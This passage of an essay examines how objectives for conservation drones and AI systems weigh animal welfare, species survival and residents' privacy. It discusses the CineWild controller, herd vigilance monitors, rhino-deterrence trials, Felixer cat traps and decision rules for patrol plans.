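Here *w* is the weight of the term and *k* sets how steeply the penalty rises inside the noise distance. At 20 metres from the giraffe, the penalty is *w*. At 24 metres it is about 14% of *w*, so moving beyond 20 metres still reduces the penalty, but by less with each extra metre.

A controller with no such terms can fill the frame with a giraffe by flying up to it. CineWild can instead zoom in by increasing the focal length, without moving the drone.

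### The simulated giraffe and tiger

Pueyo and colleagues tested three controllers on a simulated giraffe, ten times each. The first was CineWild. The second was the ordinary filming controller on which CineWild is based. It also has a zoom, but no terms for the animal's welfare. The third was the ordinary controller with one addition, a hard constraint against coming within 20 metres of the giraffe.

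| | CineWild | Ordinary controller | Fixed safety distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside the 20 m noise distance | 15% | 100% | 22% |
| Time within 1 m of that limit | 10% | not applicable | 91% |
| Mean distance from the giraffe | 23.5 m | 10.9 m | 19.8 m |
| Mean focal length | 71 mm | 35 mm | 55 mm |
| Mean error in camera angle | 27.2° | 10.9° | 26.8° |

Every run started 13 to 15 metres behind the giraffe, so most of CineWild's 15% is the time it took to back away. It framed the animal about as well as the ordinary controller did. But when the film-maker asked for a side view, CineWild had to fly a wider arc and took 53 seconds to get within 30 degrees of the requested angle, compared with 19 seconds for the ordinary controller.

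The tiger test examined whether the drone stayed out of the animal's sight. The film-maker wanted a frontal shot from 10 metres, and the noise distance was only 8 metres, so the fixed safety distance had no effect. The controller that used it spent 75% of the time in the tiger's view, about the same as the ordinary controller. CineWild spent 2.5%, all of it at the start, because the researchers had deliberately placed the drone in view. Its camera angle was worse, and it accelerated more than the other two because staying at the edge of the tiger's view required constant small corrections. When the tiger suddenly turned to face the drone, CineWild took about 11 seconds on average to get out of sight, while the other controllers took no action to do so.

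So the terms work as intended. When the researchers removed the closeness penalty but kept the 5-metre no-fly distance, the drone spent the whole giraffe test inside the noise distance.

It is unclear whether a real giraffe would benefit. Pueyo and colleagues cite field research in which giraffes reacted to drones flying lower than 60 metres and closer than 100 metres horizontally. They say they chose much shorter distances for the simulation to fit their virtual landscape. CineWild's drone would probably have been too close for the entire run, judged by the field distances. The noise distance is also only a number of metres and isn't based on a model of sound.

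The noise distance, *D*, matters far more than the weight, *w*. When the researchers raised *w* from 5 to 45, the time the drone spent inside the noise distance changed by less than two percentage points. When they changed *D*, the drone retreated to the new distance. In those runs, which started 9 metres from the giraffe, the drone spent 3.8% of the time inside a 10-metre limit and 48.9% inside a 30-metre limit, because it had further to retreat. Comparing only the percentages would favour the 10-metre setting, which is worse for the giraffe.

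A user could enter a distance of 100 metres, but focal length has to grow in proportion to distance to keep an animal the same size in the frame. At 100 metres, the average shot in the giraffe test would need a lens of roughly 300 millimetres. Some tasks may not be possible from that far away. Afridi and colleagues, who flew one and two drones over zebras in Kenya, write that identifying individual animals and assessing their body condition require low, close flights even with a zoom camera.

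The field-of-view rule applies to fewer animals than the distance rule because it can represent only those that see less than 180 degrees around them. The simulated tiger saw 37.5 degrees, although Pueyo and colleagues note that real big cats see more than 180. Zebras, antelopes and giraffes, which have eyes on the sides of their heads, would need a different model, and there may be few places near them where a drone is out of sight.

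The researchers also tried the system on hardware, with a lion puppet in place of a lion. The zoom responded correctly to what the sensors detected, but a pilot carried out the flight commands by hand, and in the visibility trial the researchers switched off the hard constraint for lack of space.

### Why optimisers press against limits

A drone required to stay at least 20 metres from an animal backed off to that distance, then moved along the boundary, spending 91% of its time within a metre of the limit. This follows from how hard constraints work. A hard constraint rules out some positions but leaves the rest of the objective to rank the others. If anything in the objective penalises moving away, even slightly, the best allowed position is on the boundary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the same pattern, in which an attribute that the objective omits ends at its floor.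 Here the attribute was distance from the animal, and the floor was 20 metres.

Drones that stay right at the minimum allowed distance from an animal are a problem because that distance is an estimate. Suppose the limit is 20 metres, but a nervous giraffe reacts at 25. A drone that moves between 20 and 60 metres away will disturb the giraffe occasionally, but one that stays at 20 metres will disturb it constantly. The giraffe may also step towards the drone, which would put the drone closer than the limit allows.

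The margin that CineWild's graded penalty leaves outside the noise distance depends on how strongly the film-maker wants to be close. With CineWild's weight of 15 and an invented penalty of 1 point for every metre between drone and animal, the total penalty is lowest about 4 metres outside the noise distance. At 5 points a metre, the margin shrinks to 0.8 metres, and at 10 points the drone moves slightly inside. Pueyo and colleagues also need the no-fly distance because a strong enough preference for closeness can outweigh the graded penalty.

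An objective can even reward a drone for flying as close to animals as its limit allows. *Drone Swarms for Animal Monitoring* (Rolland, Grøntved and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective for several drones that film a herd from different angles. To protect the animals' welfare, it penalises any drone that comes closer than a minimum distance, but it treats the animals as undisturbed anywhere beyond that distance. It also rewards sharp pictures, with a score that rises steadily as a drone approaches and peaks at the minimum distance. With a minimum of 20 metres and a maximum of 100, a drone would score 0.5 for sharpness at 60 metres, 0.88 at 30 and 1 at 20. The designers also fixed the height of the overhead drones at the minimum distance.

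*Autonomous UAV Navigation for Individual Wildlife Re-Identification* (Sun, Berger-Wolf and Kline, 2026) describes a drone that finds a zebra, turns until the animal's flank is in view, then flies towards it until the zebra fills a box of 500 by 500 pixels, enough to read its stripes. The procedure does not take disturbance into account. Sun and colleagues write that designers must add limits to protect the animals before anyone uses the system at scale, and they suggest the herd monitor described below. They tested the system on seven recorded videos, so the zebras could not react to the drone's approach. It captured a large enough image in three of them, generally because the zebra was already close.

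CineWild's field-of-view rule stops applying at 12 metres from the animal, so a drone that moves from 11.9 to 12.1 metres away escapes the whole visibility penalty at once. Pueyo and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may exploit this. In the last part of the tiger test, the film-maker asked for a frontal shot from 15 metres, and the drone flew into the tiger's view to take it. The rule allowed this because the drone was more than 12 metres away, but a tiger can presumably see a drone at 15 metres.

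Designers can't stop an optimiser from using whatever room it has, but they can set the limit well beyond the distance at which animals are known to react, so that a drone at that limit does no harm. It would also help to record how much time a drone spends near its limits. Designers can learn something from the 91% figure that they couldn't learn from the share of time spent inside the noise distance, which was 22%.

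### A monitor that counts raised heads

CineWild doesn't monitor how the animal responds, so it would keep following a giraffe at the same distance even if the giraffe was already galloping away. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts to the animals' responses. Kline, Katole and colleagues argue that a pilot flying the drone can't also watch every animal in a herd, and so tends to notice a disturbance only when the animals are about to run.

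Their software finds each animal in the drone's video and classifies what it is doing. It then calculates a score:

vigilance = animals with their heads up ÷ animals detected

The score leaves out any animal whose behaviour the system can't classify with reasonable confidence. The default alert threshold is 0.3. In a herd of eight, two raised heads give a score of 0.25 and a yellow light, and three give 0.375, which is above the threshold. If the score stays above the threshold for three video frames, or a tenth of a second, the light turns red and a chime sounds. After ten seconds above the threshold, a prompt flashes. The pilot then decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

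The pilot can also use a slider to adjust the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Kline and colleagues consider this essential because a herd's normal level of vigilance depends on the place, the time of day and whether young are present. In their experience, a threshold of about 0.5 suits animals used to people, and about 0.2 those that are not.

They ran the software on video from seven past missions over zebras, giraffes and Przewalski's horses, at heights of 15 to 25 metres. The animals fled in four of the missions. The score had first crossed the threshold 22, 38, 53 and 91 seconds before they fled. The average warning of 51 seconds would be ample time to stop a drone.

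The best-known result comes from a simulation. Manual flights averaged 14 seconds of adverse behaviour per mission. Kline and colleagues project that this would have fallen to 1 second, a cut of 93%, if a pilot had responded to each alert within 5 seconds. No drone flew under the monitor's control, and no pilot received its alerts. The projection assumes that pausing or retreating would have calmed the animals. Kline and colleagues say that old recordings can't show whether it would have, and this is the main thing a field trial would need to test.

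The 93% figure has other weaknesses. The fairest comparison in the paper is probably with flights in which software followed the herd but did not monitor vigilance. Those flights averaged 0.3 seconds of adverse behaviour according to the text, or 2 seconds according to the table, so the monitor had little left to improve. They were also much shorter than the manual flights, and three of the four took place at a conservation centre in Ohio, where the animals may be calmer around people and machines than those in Kenya. It is also unclear what the seconds measure, because the main text counts raised heads as adverse behaviour, while a list of symbols in the appendix counts running.

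The 51-second warning is better supported because it is based on what the animals did. But the paper doesn't report the number of false alarms, so the warning's usefulness is hard to judge. Grazing animals often raise their heads to look for predators, which could set off many false alarms. A monitor that sounded every two minutes would also give early warning whenever the animals fled, but pilots would soon ignore it.

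False alarms are more likely with small herds. In a group of three, a single raised head gives a score of 0.33 and sets off the alert. Small groups are also more watchful. In *KABR-TOOLS*, Kline, Kholiavchenko and colleagues (2025) found that the share of time Grevy's zebras spent with their heads up was 32 percentage points higher in herds of up to three than in larger herds. The sample was only about 20 animals, and some may have been looking up at the drones that filmed them. Still, an alert with a fixed threshold of 0.3 will probably go off too often over three zebras.

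The warning may come too late when drones fly over a group of about thirty zebras. In one of Afridi and colleagues' flights with two drones, a single zebra in a group of 32 panicked and set off the rest. If the others were still grazing when it bolted, the score would have been 0.03 (one animal in 32) and the light would have been green.

### Calm that may not be calm

Drones can't measure stress, so both systems use a substitute. CineWild uses distance and angle, and the monitor uses raised heads. The monitor could therefore miss hidden stress like that of the wild bears in Minnesota. CineWild doesn't depend on visible signs of fear, so it could protect those bears if its distance were based on heart rates measured in bears. Nobody has made such measurements for most species.

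The person who sets the threshold usually wants the footage. This conflict is weaker for a biologist than for a film crew, because a frightened herd doesn't behave naturally and spoils the data. But the way the monitor measures success gives pilots a reason to raise the threshold. Kline and colleagues count a video frame as usable if the animals are visible and the vigilance score is below the threshold, so a pilot who moves the slider from 0.3 to 0.5 will hear fewer alarms and record more usable frames even though the herd is just as nervous. Someone other than the pilot could set the threshold before take-off, and the software could log every change.

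Habituation is a particular problem for a monitor that relies on animals' visible reactions. The University of Oxford (2025) reports a study in which elephants showed fewer signs of disturbance both during a single flight and after repeated flights. This is good if the elephants no longer mind the drone, but if they have only stopped reacting, the monitor will miss their continuing stress. Habituation could also cause problems for farmers. People use drones to drive elephants away, and elephants have reliably run from them, possibly because the propellers sound like a swarm of bees. A herd that has learned to ignore a research drone might also ignore a drone sent to drive it away.

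The risk will grow if the monitor takes control of the drone. Kline and colleagues plan a version that approaches more slowly when more heads are up. The same rule would make the drone approach faster as a herd got used to the flights and fewer animals raised their heads. And if closer pictures are worth more and the limit is 0.3, the drone's best position is one where just under 30% of the herd is staring at it.

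Combining the two approaches could address some of the weaknesses of each. A park could use field studies to set a minimum distance and use the monitor only to increase it. The drone would then back away from alarmed animals but never go closer than the minimum, even if the animals looked calm. The park would lose some close-up footage of herds that really don't mind the drone.

### Field protocols and the 2026 trials

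Biologists already limit disturbance with much simpler rules. *FERAL* describes how researchers filmed herds of Grevy's zebras in Kenya in 2017 and 2018. They kept the drone about 85 metres above the animals and ended the session if the zebras seemed disturbed, for example by running away. If a group stayed calm and in range, they could observe it for 45 to 50 minutes over three flights. The missions that Kline and colleagues analysed were flown at less than a third of that height, and the manual ones lasted 12 minutes on average. The two sets of flights had different purposes, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but it suggests that flying higher can do much of what the monitor is meant to do.

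Afridi and colleagues followed a stricter routine. They launched about 500 metres from the zebras, climbed to full height before approaching, flew in at 3 to 5 metres a second and hovered for no more than a minute. One crew member only watched the animals, and the crew stopped at once if they saw distress. Having a separate observer solves the problem of the overloaded pilot without any software, but it requires one more person in the field. A useful trial of the monitor would compare it with a pilot and an observer, as well as with a pilot alone.

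The routine did not prevent every disturbance. All five flights with two drones made the zebras move away, and during one of them the whole herd ran. A rule to stop when animals are distressed limits how long the disturbance lasts, but it can't prevent the first fright. Height rules also fail when the task needs detail. Sun and colleagues found that zebras filmed from above 30 metres were mostly too small in the picture to identify.

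Field trials of more automated systems have begun. In *Drone Swarms for Multi-Perspective Monitoring of Large Mammals in their Natural Habitats*, Rolland, Meier and colleagues (2026) flew 12 missions over zebras at Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya, using three drones positioned by software. They describe the method as non-intrusive. According to their abstract, the pictures were good enough to use, but the software was too slow to keep up with the herd. The abstract gives no figure for the zebras' reactions. Such a figure would have been valuable because Afridi and colleagues, working at the same conservancy, recorded much stronger reactions to two drones than to one. Rolland and colleagues planned another campaign for mid-2026.

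Both trials belong to WildDrone, a research network funded by the European Union. Lundquist, Afridi and colleagues (2026) report in *WildDrone* that the network's members have flown drones towards lions and zebras at various heights and speeds to find low-impact ways to approach them, and that this work was still under way in January 2026. None of these trials tested CineWild or the vigilance monitor.

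The network is also redesigning propellers to make drones quieter, which would reduce disturbance whatever the controller does. But Lundquist and colleagues warn that a completely silent drone could make surveillance and misuse easier. The women gathering firewood at Corbett could hear the drones that rangers flew over them, but they would not have heard a silent one.

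## How to weigh species, individual animals and people against one another

A silent drone would disturb a zebra herd less, but it would deprive the women at Corbett of the only warning they had that a drone was nearby. Even if park managers could measure both effects exactly, they would still have to decide how much a calm herd matters relative to a woman's privacy before they could choose whether to buy one.

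### Species and individual animals

Most conservation objectives aim at the survival of species, whereas a welfare objective aims at how well individual animals live. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, the ethicists Coghlan and Parker (2023) point out that a species may die out from breeding too little without any animal coming to harm, while factory farming harms individual animals without endangering their species.

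Suppose a park can protect either the last 40 vultures in a region or 400 common antelopes. If it aims to conserve species, it protects the vultures. If it aims to protect animal welfare, it protects the antelopes, unless it values a vulture's life at more than ten times an antelope's. The two aims also differ on disturbance. If a drone frightens a thousand gulls but every chick still fledges, the gulls' welfare has suffered even though the species has lost nothing.

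The PAWS payoff serves neither aim well, because it treats every species alike and doesn't measure suffering.

### The dispute over compassionate conservation

Supporters of the *compassionate conservation* movement say conservationists should not deliberately harm sentient animals, even to save a species. Mainstream conservationists accept some killing, particularly of introduced predators.

The best argument for compassionate conservation is about consistency. In *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*, Wallach, Batavia and colleagues (2020) hold that every sentient animal is a person, meaning someone who is owed respect and is not merely a means to other ends. They grant, for the sake of argument, that killing foxes may be necessary to save a native species. But that shows the killing is right only if whatever is necessary to save native species is acceptable, and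 in practice conservationists assume this only for animals. Nobody would call a cull of people compassionate, whatever the method or result. Wallach and colleagues argue that mental abilities can't justify treating animals differently, since many animals have emotions, intelligence and relationships.

Hayward, Callen and colleagues (2019) reply in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* that sparing a predator harms its prey. If Australians leave introduced foxes and cats alone, they argue, vast numbers of native animals will suffer and die, and many species will eventually disappear. They add that it makes no difference to a dying animal who kills it, and that professional hunters usually kill more humanely than predators do. They also argue that a species is a line of descent, which extinction ends, and not just a collection of individuals.

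This reply combines a welfare argument with a species argument, and the two support different objectives. A fox that ate a hundred introduced rabbits instead of a hundred native marsupials would have just as many victims but would put no native species at risk. The welfare argument would still support shooting the fox, but the species argument would not. Hayward and colleagues say that conservation rests on valuing native species more highly, so the species argument seems to matter more to them.

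The welfare argument is also harder to prove. *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology* points out that killing a fox spares the prey it would have eaten. But another fox may move in, or the prey may starve. Wallach and colleagues say that most lethal programmes lack proper monitoring and that some have made matters worse. Hayward and colleagues respond with successes, such as fox control that helped native marsupials survive and squirrel control that let Europe's red squirrels spread. These are good evidence about populations, but they don't show whether total suffering fell.

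Compassionate conservation is weakest when the only choice is between killing some animals and losing a species. Wallach and colleagues admit that they have no easy answer, and that recognising animals as persons "does not mean that one never harms a person". *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist*, whose author shares many of the movement's aims, raises the concern that a well-meant decision could still have dire consequences for animals. *Consequences Matter*, which criticises the movement, accepts a duty to minimise harm and to use non-lethal methods where feasible.

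Compassionate and traditional conservationists may therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Coghlan and Cardilini (2022), in *A critical review of the compassionate conservation debate*, find that the compassionate conservation movement allows some variety in values and scientific judgement. Bobier and Allen (2022) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*. Software designers can't rely on this convergence, though. A manager can decide case by case, but designers have to specify in advance whether the objective forbids killing or treats it as a harm that other benefits can outweigh.

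### Rhinos driven away from danger

Penny, White and colleagues (2019) tested whether disturbance, discussed so far as a harm, could protect rhinos. Poachers killed more than 1,000 African rhinos a year between 2013 and 2017. *Using drones and sirens to elicit avoidance behaviour in white rhinoceros* examined whether a reserve could frighten the animals away from dangerous places such as boundary fences.

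The researchers worked with dehorned white rhinos on a private reserve of 47 square kilometres in South Africa. They flew a Mavic Pro, the quietest drone in the Namibian trials, at 12 rhinos, three times at each of three heights. The drone took off at least 150 metres away and flew straight towards the animals at about 10 metres a second. If the rhinos moved away, it chased them for up to a minute. The researchers also played sounds to 12 rhinos from loudspeakers on a vehicle. The table gives the median distance the rhinos moved in a minute on first exposure.

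| What the rhinos met | Median distance moved (m) |
|---|---|
| Drone at 20 m or lower | 61 |
| Drone at 60 m | 20 |
| Drone at 100 m | 10 |
| Siren | 46 |
| Recording of angry bees | 0 |
| Recording of a dove | 0 |

Ropes soaked in chilli oil didn't work at all, because the rhinos stopped to sniff and chew them. The drone's height clearly mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about which heights differed. Its text reports a significant difference between the lowest and highest flights, while its table of comparisons shows one between the lowest and middle flights instead.

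A move of 61 metres would hardly take a rhino out of a poacher's reach. But many of the animals kept running after the minute was up, and two runs covered more than 500 metres without any pursuit. The experiment measured movement and alertness, but not whether driving rhinos away reduces poaching or how much stress it causes.

A drone penalised for disturbance would not make these flights. Rewarding it for every metre a rhino moves would be worse, because it would then try to frighten the animals. The rhinos let the drone come closer over repeated flights, and they hardly moved during the later ones at 100 metres. Penny and colleagues suggest that flying faster, or within a few metres of the animal, would keep the method working. An optimiser rewarded for each metre would probably find the same tactics. It would also learn to chase mothers with calves, which fled from the drone at all three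 heights.

The rhinos are the easier of this section's two hard cases because the animal that is frightened is also the one that may benefit. Suppose poachers would kill one in 500 of the rhinos near a fence on a given night, and driving the rhinos away always prevents this. Each rhino then endures a few minutes of fear to avoid a 0.2% chance of being shot, which seems worthwhile. On a night without poachers, the rhino is frightened for no benefit. The objective should therefore reward the expected reduction in danger to each rhino, minus the harm of frightening it. This fits Penny and colleagues' recommendation to use the method mainly on small private reserves at times of high risk, such as around a full moon.

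### Machines that kill cats

Killing a cat to save a bilby does not benefit the cat. Cats kill an estimated 2.5 billion native animals a year in Australia, according to the anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith's *The bush turkey among the cats* (2025). The Felixer, a stationary device used there, detects a passing cat and sprays it with a gel containing the poison 1080. The cat dies after licking the gel off its fur. Early Felixers used laser sensors to detect a cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way, but they also fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The makers then added an AI camera.

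For *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (2024), Pedler, Read and colleagues ran up to nine Felixer traps in a desert national park over 30 months. The traps fired on 292 of the 1,144 occasions when a cat passed. They also fired 11 times at something other than a cat or fox: nine kangaroos, a bilby and a tumbleweed. People passed the traps 273 times, and none of the traps fired at them.

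The researchers report that the devices were 99.93% accurate at sparing non-targets. That figure includes thousands of passes by vehicles and blowing debris, so it understates the risk to a kangaroo. Under the less cautious of two settings, the devices fired on 2.25% of passing kangaroos. The model with the AI camera made no such errors, but it ran for only 601 nights. The older models would probably have made one or two errors in that time, so the clean record could be luck. Western Australia's conservation department, DBCA, reports no misidentifications in 868 detections of numbats and 503 of chuditch, two native marsupials.

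All these figures measure whether the device identified the right species. A sprayed bilby and a missed cat count as errors, and a poisoned cat counts as a success however it dies. The people involved do consider the cats' welfare, but this affects which device they choose and has no effect on when it fires. Pedler and colleagues fitted some cats with collars, partly to learn how long they took to die, and Reardon-Smith says that practitioners want the most humane method they can find.

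Even people who accept the killing have a reason to include the cats' suffering in the objective. A small penalty would be enough, as with the herd under the survey drone. It would stop the system from choosing a slower poison because it was a cent cheaper, while still allowing it to kill every cat.

The case for killing cats also depends on whether it works. Reardon-Smith notes that the benefits are clear where people remove every cat from a fenced area, and more doubtful where cat numbers hardly fall. In the desert trial, cats were less active where the devices operated than in a neighbouring area, but the first area was partly fenced and the second was not, which may explain some of the difference. Inside a fully fenced haven, the devices removed one of two intruding cats.

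### Animals in AI ethics

Coghlan and Parker classify poison-spraying devices as an intentional harm that society accepts. They argue that writers on AI ethics have largely ignored animals, and they name the philosopher Peter Singer among the few who have begun to correct this. Singer is known for the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whatever the species. Under this principle, the cat's interests must be counted, but killing it may still be permissible because the interests of its prey count equally.

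Coghlan and Parker's framework sorts the ways in which AI can harm animals into five groups.

| Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended, and illegal or condemned | Poachers hack tracking data to find protected animals |
| Intended, but legal or accepted | Devices recognise feral animals and poison them |
| Unintended and direct | Flashes from automatic cameras change the habits of nocturnal animals |
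| Unintended and indirect | Mining and energy use for AI damage habitats |
| Benefits forgone | Conservation groups lack the money to build AI that would protect animals |

One of their cases resembles the function creep that people near parks fear. In 2015, the government of Western Australia ordered the killing of a great white shark, a protected species. Officials knew the shark was there only because scientists had tagged it for research.

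The framework covers harm to individual animals, not to species. Leonie Bossert objected in *Benefitting Nonhuman Animals with AI* (2023) that avoiding harm is not enough, and that AI could also help animals live good lives. In *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (2024), Coghlan and Parker welcomed the idea but defended their focus on harm. They argued that a technology company may have no duty to make animals' lives better, but normally has a duty not to make them worse. Regulators also tend to work by assessing risks, and enthusiasm for benefits can hide harms. Their reply is convincing for a company that makes self-driving cars, but it fits conservation less well. A reserve exists partly to benefit animals, and listing only the harms would make the rhino flights look worse than they may be.

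Coghlan and Parker's framework sets out what a designer should look for, but they deliberately leave open how much animals matter compared with people. A park couldn't safely leave that decision to a language model. Coghlan and Parker cite a 2022 study in which Hagendorff and colleagues argued that language models and image-recognition systems absorb prejudices against animals from their training data. Newer models may differ, but a model's answer would still be a value judgement that would need defending like any other.

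### Three patrol plans and five rules

Suppose poachers will kill 40 animals in a park this season unless somebody stops them, and the park has three plans to choose from. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Animals saved | Hours of disturbance | Residents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drones over the whole park | 30 | 200 | 60 |
| B: drones over the interior only | 24 | 120 | 10 |
| C: rangers on foot | 15 | 20 | 0 |

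No plan is best on every count, so the choice depends on the rule for combining them.

| Rule | Setting used here | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One animal's life equals 50 hours of disturbance or 20 residents recorded | A |
| Hard constraint | Record at most 20 residents, then save the most animals | B |
| Strict priority | Record the fewest residents, and use animals saved only to break ties | C |
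| Protecting the worst-off | Make the worst-served group as well off as possible | B |
| Acceptable under many weights | Keep the largest shortfall small across four sets of weights | B |

A *weighted sum* converts everything into one unit. Here the score is the number of animals saved, minus 0.02 for each hour of disturbance and 0.05 for each resident recorded. Plan A scores 23, B scores 21.1 and C scores 14.6. If the park raises the penalty for each resident recorded above 0.088, so that about 11 residents count as much as one animal, B scores higher than A. Anyone can see the weights and dispute them, but under this rule enough of one good can outweigh any amount of harm.

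The *hard constraint* rules out plan A, however many animals it saves. But the planner would still record up to 20 residents to save one more animal, just as the filming drone stayed right at its 20-metre limit.

*Strict priority* ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. If the park puts residents first, it chooses plan C, and nine more animals die than under plan B so that ten people stay out of the pictures. The same rule would let a thousand animals die to keep one person out of one photograph. If the park put animals first, it would choose plan A, even if A saved only one more animal than B and recorded the whole district. Exact ties are rare, so the lower goals hardly ever affect the choice.

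To *protect the worst-off*, the park needs a common scale for comparing the groups. Suppose 100% means that all 40 hunted animals survive, no animals are disturbed and no residents are recorded, while 0% means that none of the 40 survive, there are 250 hours of disturbance or 100 residents are recorded. Plan A then gives the hunted animals 75%, the disturbed animals 20% and the residents 40%. The corresponding figures are 60%, 52% and 90% for plan B, and 38%, 92% and 100% for plan C. Plan B is the best choice under this rule because its lowest figure, 52%, is higher than the lowest for A (20%) or C (38%). If the park instead sets 0% at 150 hours of disturbance, the disturbed animals' figure under B drops to 20% and plan C becomes the best choice. If the rule applies to individuals instead of groups, plan A is best, because the worst-off individuals are the animals that die and the fewest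 die under A.

The last rule suits people who can't agree on the weights. The park scores each plan under several plausible sets of weights, finds how far each plan falls behind the best one under each set, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Cost of an hour, cost of a resident | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05 | 23 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| 0.02, 0.50 | −4 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
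| 0.10, 0.05 | 7 | 11.5 | 13 |
| 0.10, 0.50 | −20 | 7 | 13 |
| Largest shortfall | 33 | 6 | 8.4 |

Plan B never falls more than 6 points behind, which makes it a sensible compromise, but this result depends on which weights the park considers plausible. If some residents persuade the park that recording one person might be as bad as losing one animal, B can fall 11 points behind and C becomes the safer choice. Who has the authority to set the range of plausible weights is a separate question.

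Plan B ranks first under three of the five rules, but only because of these particular settings. The first column also doesn't show the dispute about species. If the foot patrols in plan C guard the region's last vultures, a park that aims to prevent extinctions might choose C whatever the other columns show.

### Harms that nobody may trade

Someone who believes in rights would object to the table itself, because it lets enough saved animals outweigh a harm to a person. The objection is strongest for serious harms. Residents near Kruger and Murchison Falls say that rangers or other security forces beat suspects. If a planner counted a beating as equal to the loss of 1,000 animals, it would approve the beating to save 1,001, and a higher number would only raise that threshold. On this view, the park may not beat anyone, however many rhinos it would save, so the planner needs a hard constraint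 of zero beatings.

Consent matters too, because people can waive some of their rights. The table counts everyone a device records, but a rights-based rule would count only those who had not agreed to be recorded. Plan B would be permissible if all ten residents had freely agreed, but if one had refused, the park would have to change the plan or fall back on C.

If the rule covered every harm, a park could do nothing, because any patrol might arrest the wrong person and any camera might photograph a passer-by. A park therefore needs a short list of things it will never do or knowingly allow, such as beating suspects, raiding homes without legal grounds or sharing intimate pictures. It can weigh lesser harms, perhaps including a photograph that staff delete the same day. People will disagree about where the list should end, but that does not justify treating beatings as a harm to be weighed.

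It is harder to explain why the list should protect only people. Wallach and colleagues would put the cat on it too. Coghlan and Parker describe an argument that makes the cat difficult to exclude, which is that some humans have mental abilities similar to those of animals, and we think those humans' interests count. Anyone who reserves absolute protection for humans therefore needs a reason other than intelligence. Wallach and colleagues do allow that we may owe different things to different persons. That would allow a park to absolutely rule out beating people but give a cat's life a high but finite weight, whereas the Felixer's objective gives it none.

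## Who may speak for those absent from the objective

The choice between a park's patrol plans can depend on the weight given to each harm, so the people who set the weights hold much of the power. If park staff set them alone, residents and animals must rely on the staff's goodwill. Several institutions could change that. Some let residents refuse a project or control its data, and others appoint people to speak for animals or a river.

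### Consent in international law

*Free, prior and informed consent* means that Indigenous peoples agree to a project before it starts, without pressure and knowing what it involves. The United Nations (2007) adopted this standard in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 32, states must consult Indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their consent before approving any project that affects their lands. Article 30 restricts military activities on those lands to cases where a public interest justifies them or the people agree. This restriction might apply to soldiers hunting poachers, although a government could argue that protecting rhinos is a public interest.

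A UN advisory body explained the standard in detail in the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018). In outline:

- *Free*: nobody threatens or criminalises the people, and they choose who represents them.
- *Prior*: talks begin while the project is still an idea, before anyone has settled the crucial details.
- *Informed*: the people learn, in a language they understand, how large the project is, what it is for, whether it is reversible and what harm it could do.
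- *Consent*: they agree explicitly to each part of the project, may refuse, and review their agreement at times the parties have set.

Before a park adopted a patrol model like PAWS, residents would therefore need to know what counts as success, and that the model learns from past patrols and so may keep sending rangers to the same villages. The park can't publish its patrol routes, because poachers would read them too, but residents can judge the objective, the data and the list of forbidden places without them. Residents who agreed to a camera network for counting tigers would not, by that alone, have agreed to the use of photographs of people in court.

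The standard has limited legal force because a UN declaration is not a treaty. The Expert Mechanism also ties the need for consent to how seriously a project affects a people's lives or land. A dozen cameras might fall below that level, though the people affected should have a major part in deciding whether they do. A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and has to prove that its action is necessary and proportionate. Some courts have been stricter. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), which was not about conservation, Canada's Supreme Court held that a community with a recognised right to control land must consent to its use, unless the government passes a demanding test.

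The standard doesn't cover villagers who are not Indigenous. It also gives rights to peoples rather than individuals, so a woman whose community has approved the cameras can't use it to refuse them and would need a privacy law instead.

### Principles for surveillance technology

Voluntary guidelines cover more people. In 2021 Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues, in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data*, proposed seven:

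1. Recognise that the technology can affect people.
2. Use it only where it is necessary and proportionate.
3. Assess all its effects on people beforehand.
4. Seek consent from those it may observe.
5. Be open and accountable about its use.
6. Respect people's rights and vulnerabilities.
7. Protect the data.

"Necessary" means that no less intrusive method would work, and installing nothing must always remain an option. A park that wants to reuse its tiger cameras to catch woodcutters should repeat the whole assessment.

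The paper accepts that law enforcement may sometimes watch people without their consent or knowledge, and asks only that someone first establish that this is lawful and legitimate. That exception could cover most anti-poaching work. The paper also advises researchers outside government not to hand over data about people routinely, but that advice can't help where a government department owns the cameras.

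The seven authors drafted the principles and then invited comments from technology users on an online forum and Twitter for less than two weeks. One author, Simlai, had done long fieldwork among residents at Corbett, but the people in the pictures had no direct part in the drafting. The authors call the principles provisional and want others to test them.

The principles have had some effect. Mongabay India reports that the journal *Oryx* has added them to its ethical standards for authors, along with a separate code for camera traps. A journal can reject a paper, but it can't enforce its standards on a park that never submits one. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has passed a resolution on the need for a global policy on AI in conservation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Uncovering the Social and Political Implications of Conservation Technology*.

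*Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* adapts the set to AI and points out that data is hard to trace or remove once a model has been trained on it, a difficulty that cameras alone don't raise. A resident who withdraws consent can have a photograph deleted, but whatever the model learned from it may remain.

### How consultation fails

Suppose a park sets its planner to maximise snare detections and then calls a village meeting. Residents can still ask for patrols at a different hour, but it is too late for them to ask whether the park should be counting snares at all, or whether the money would be better spent on fencing to keep elephants out of the maize.

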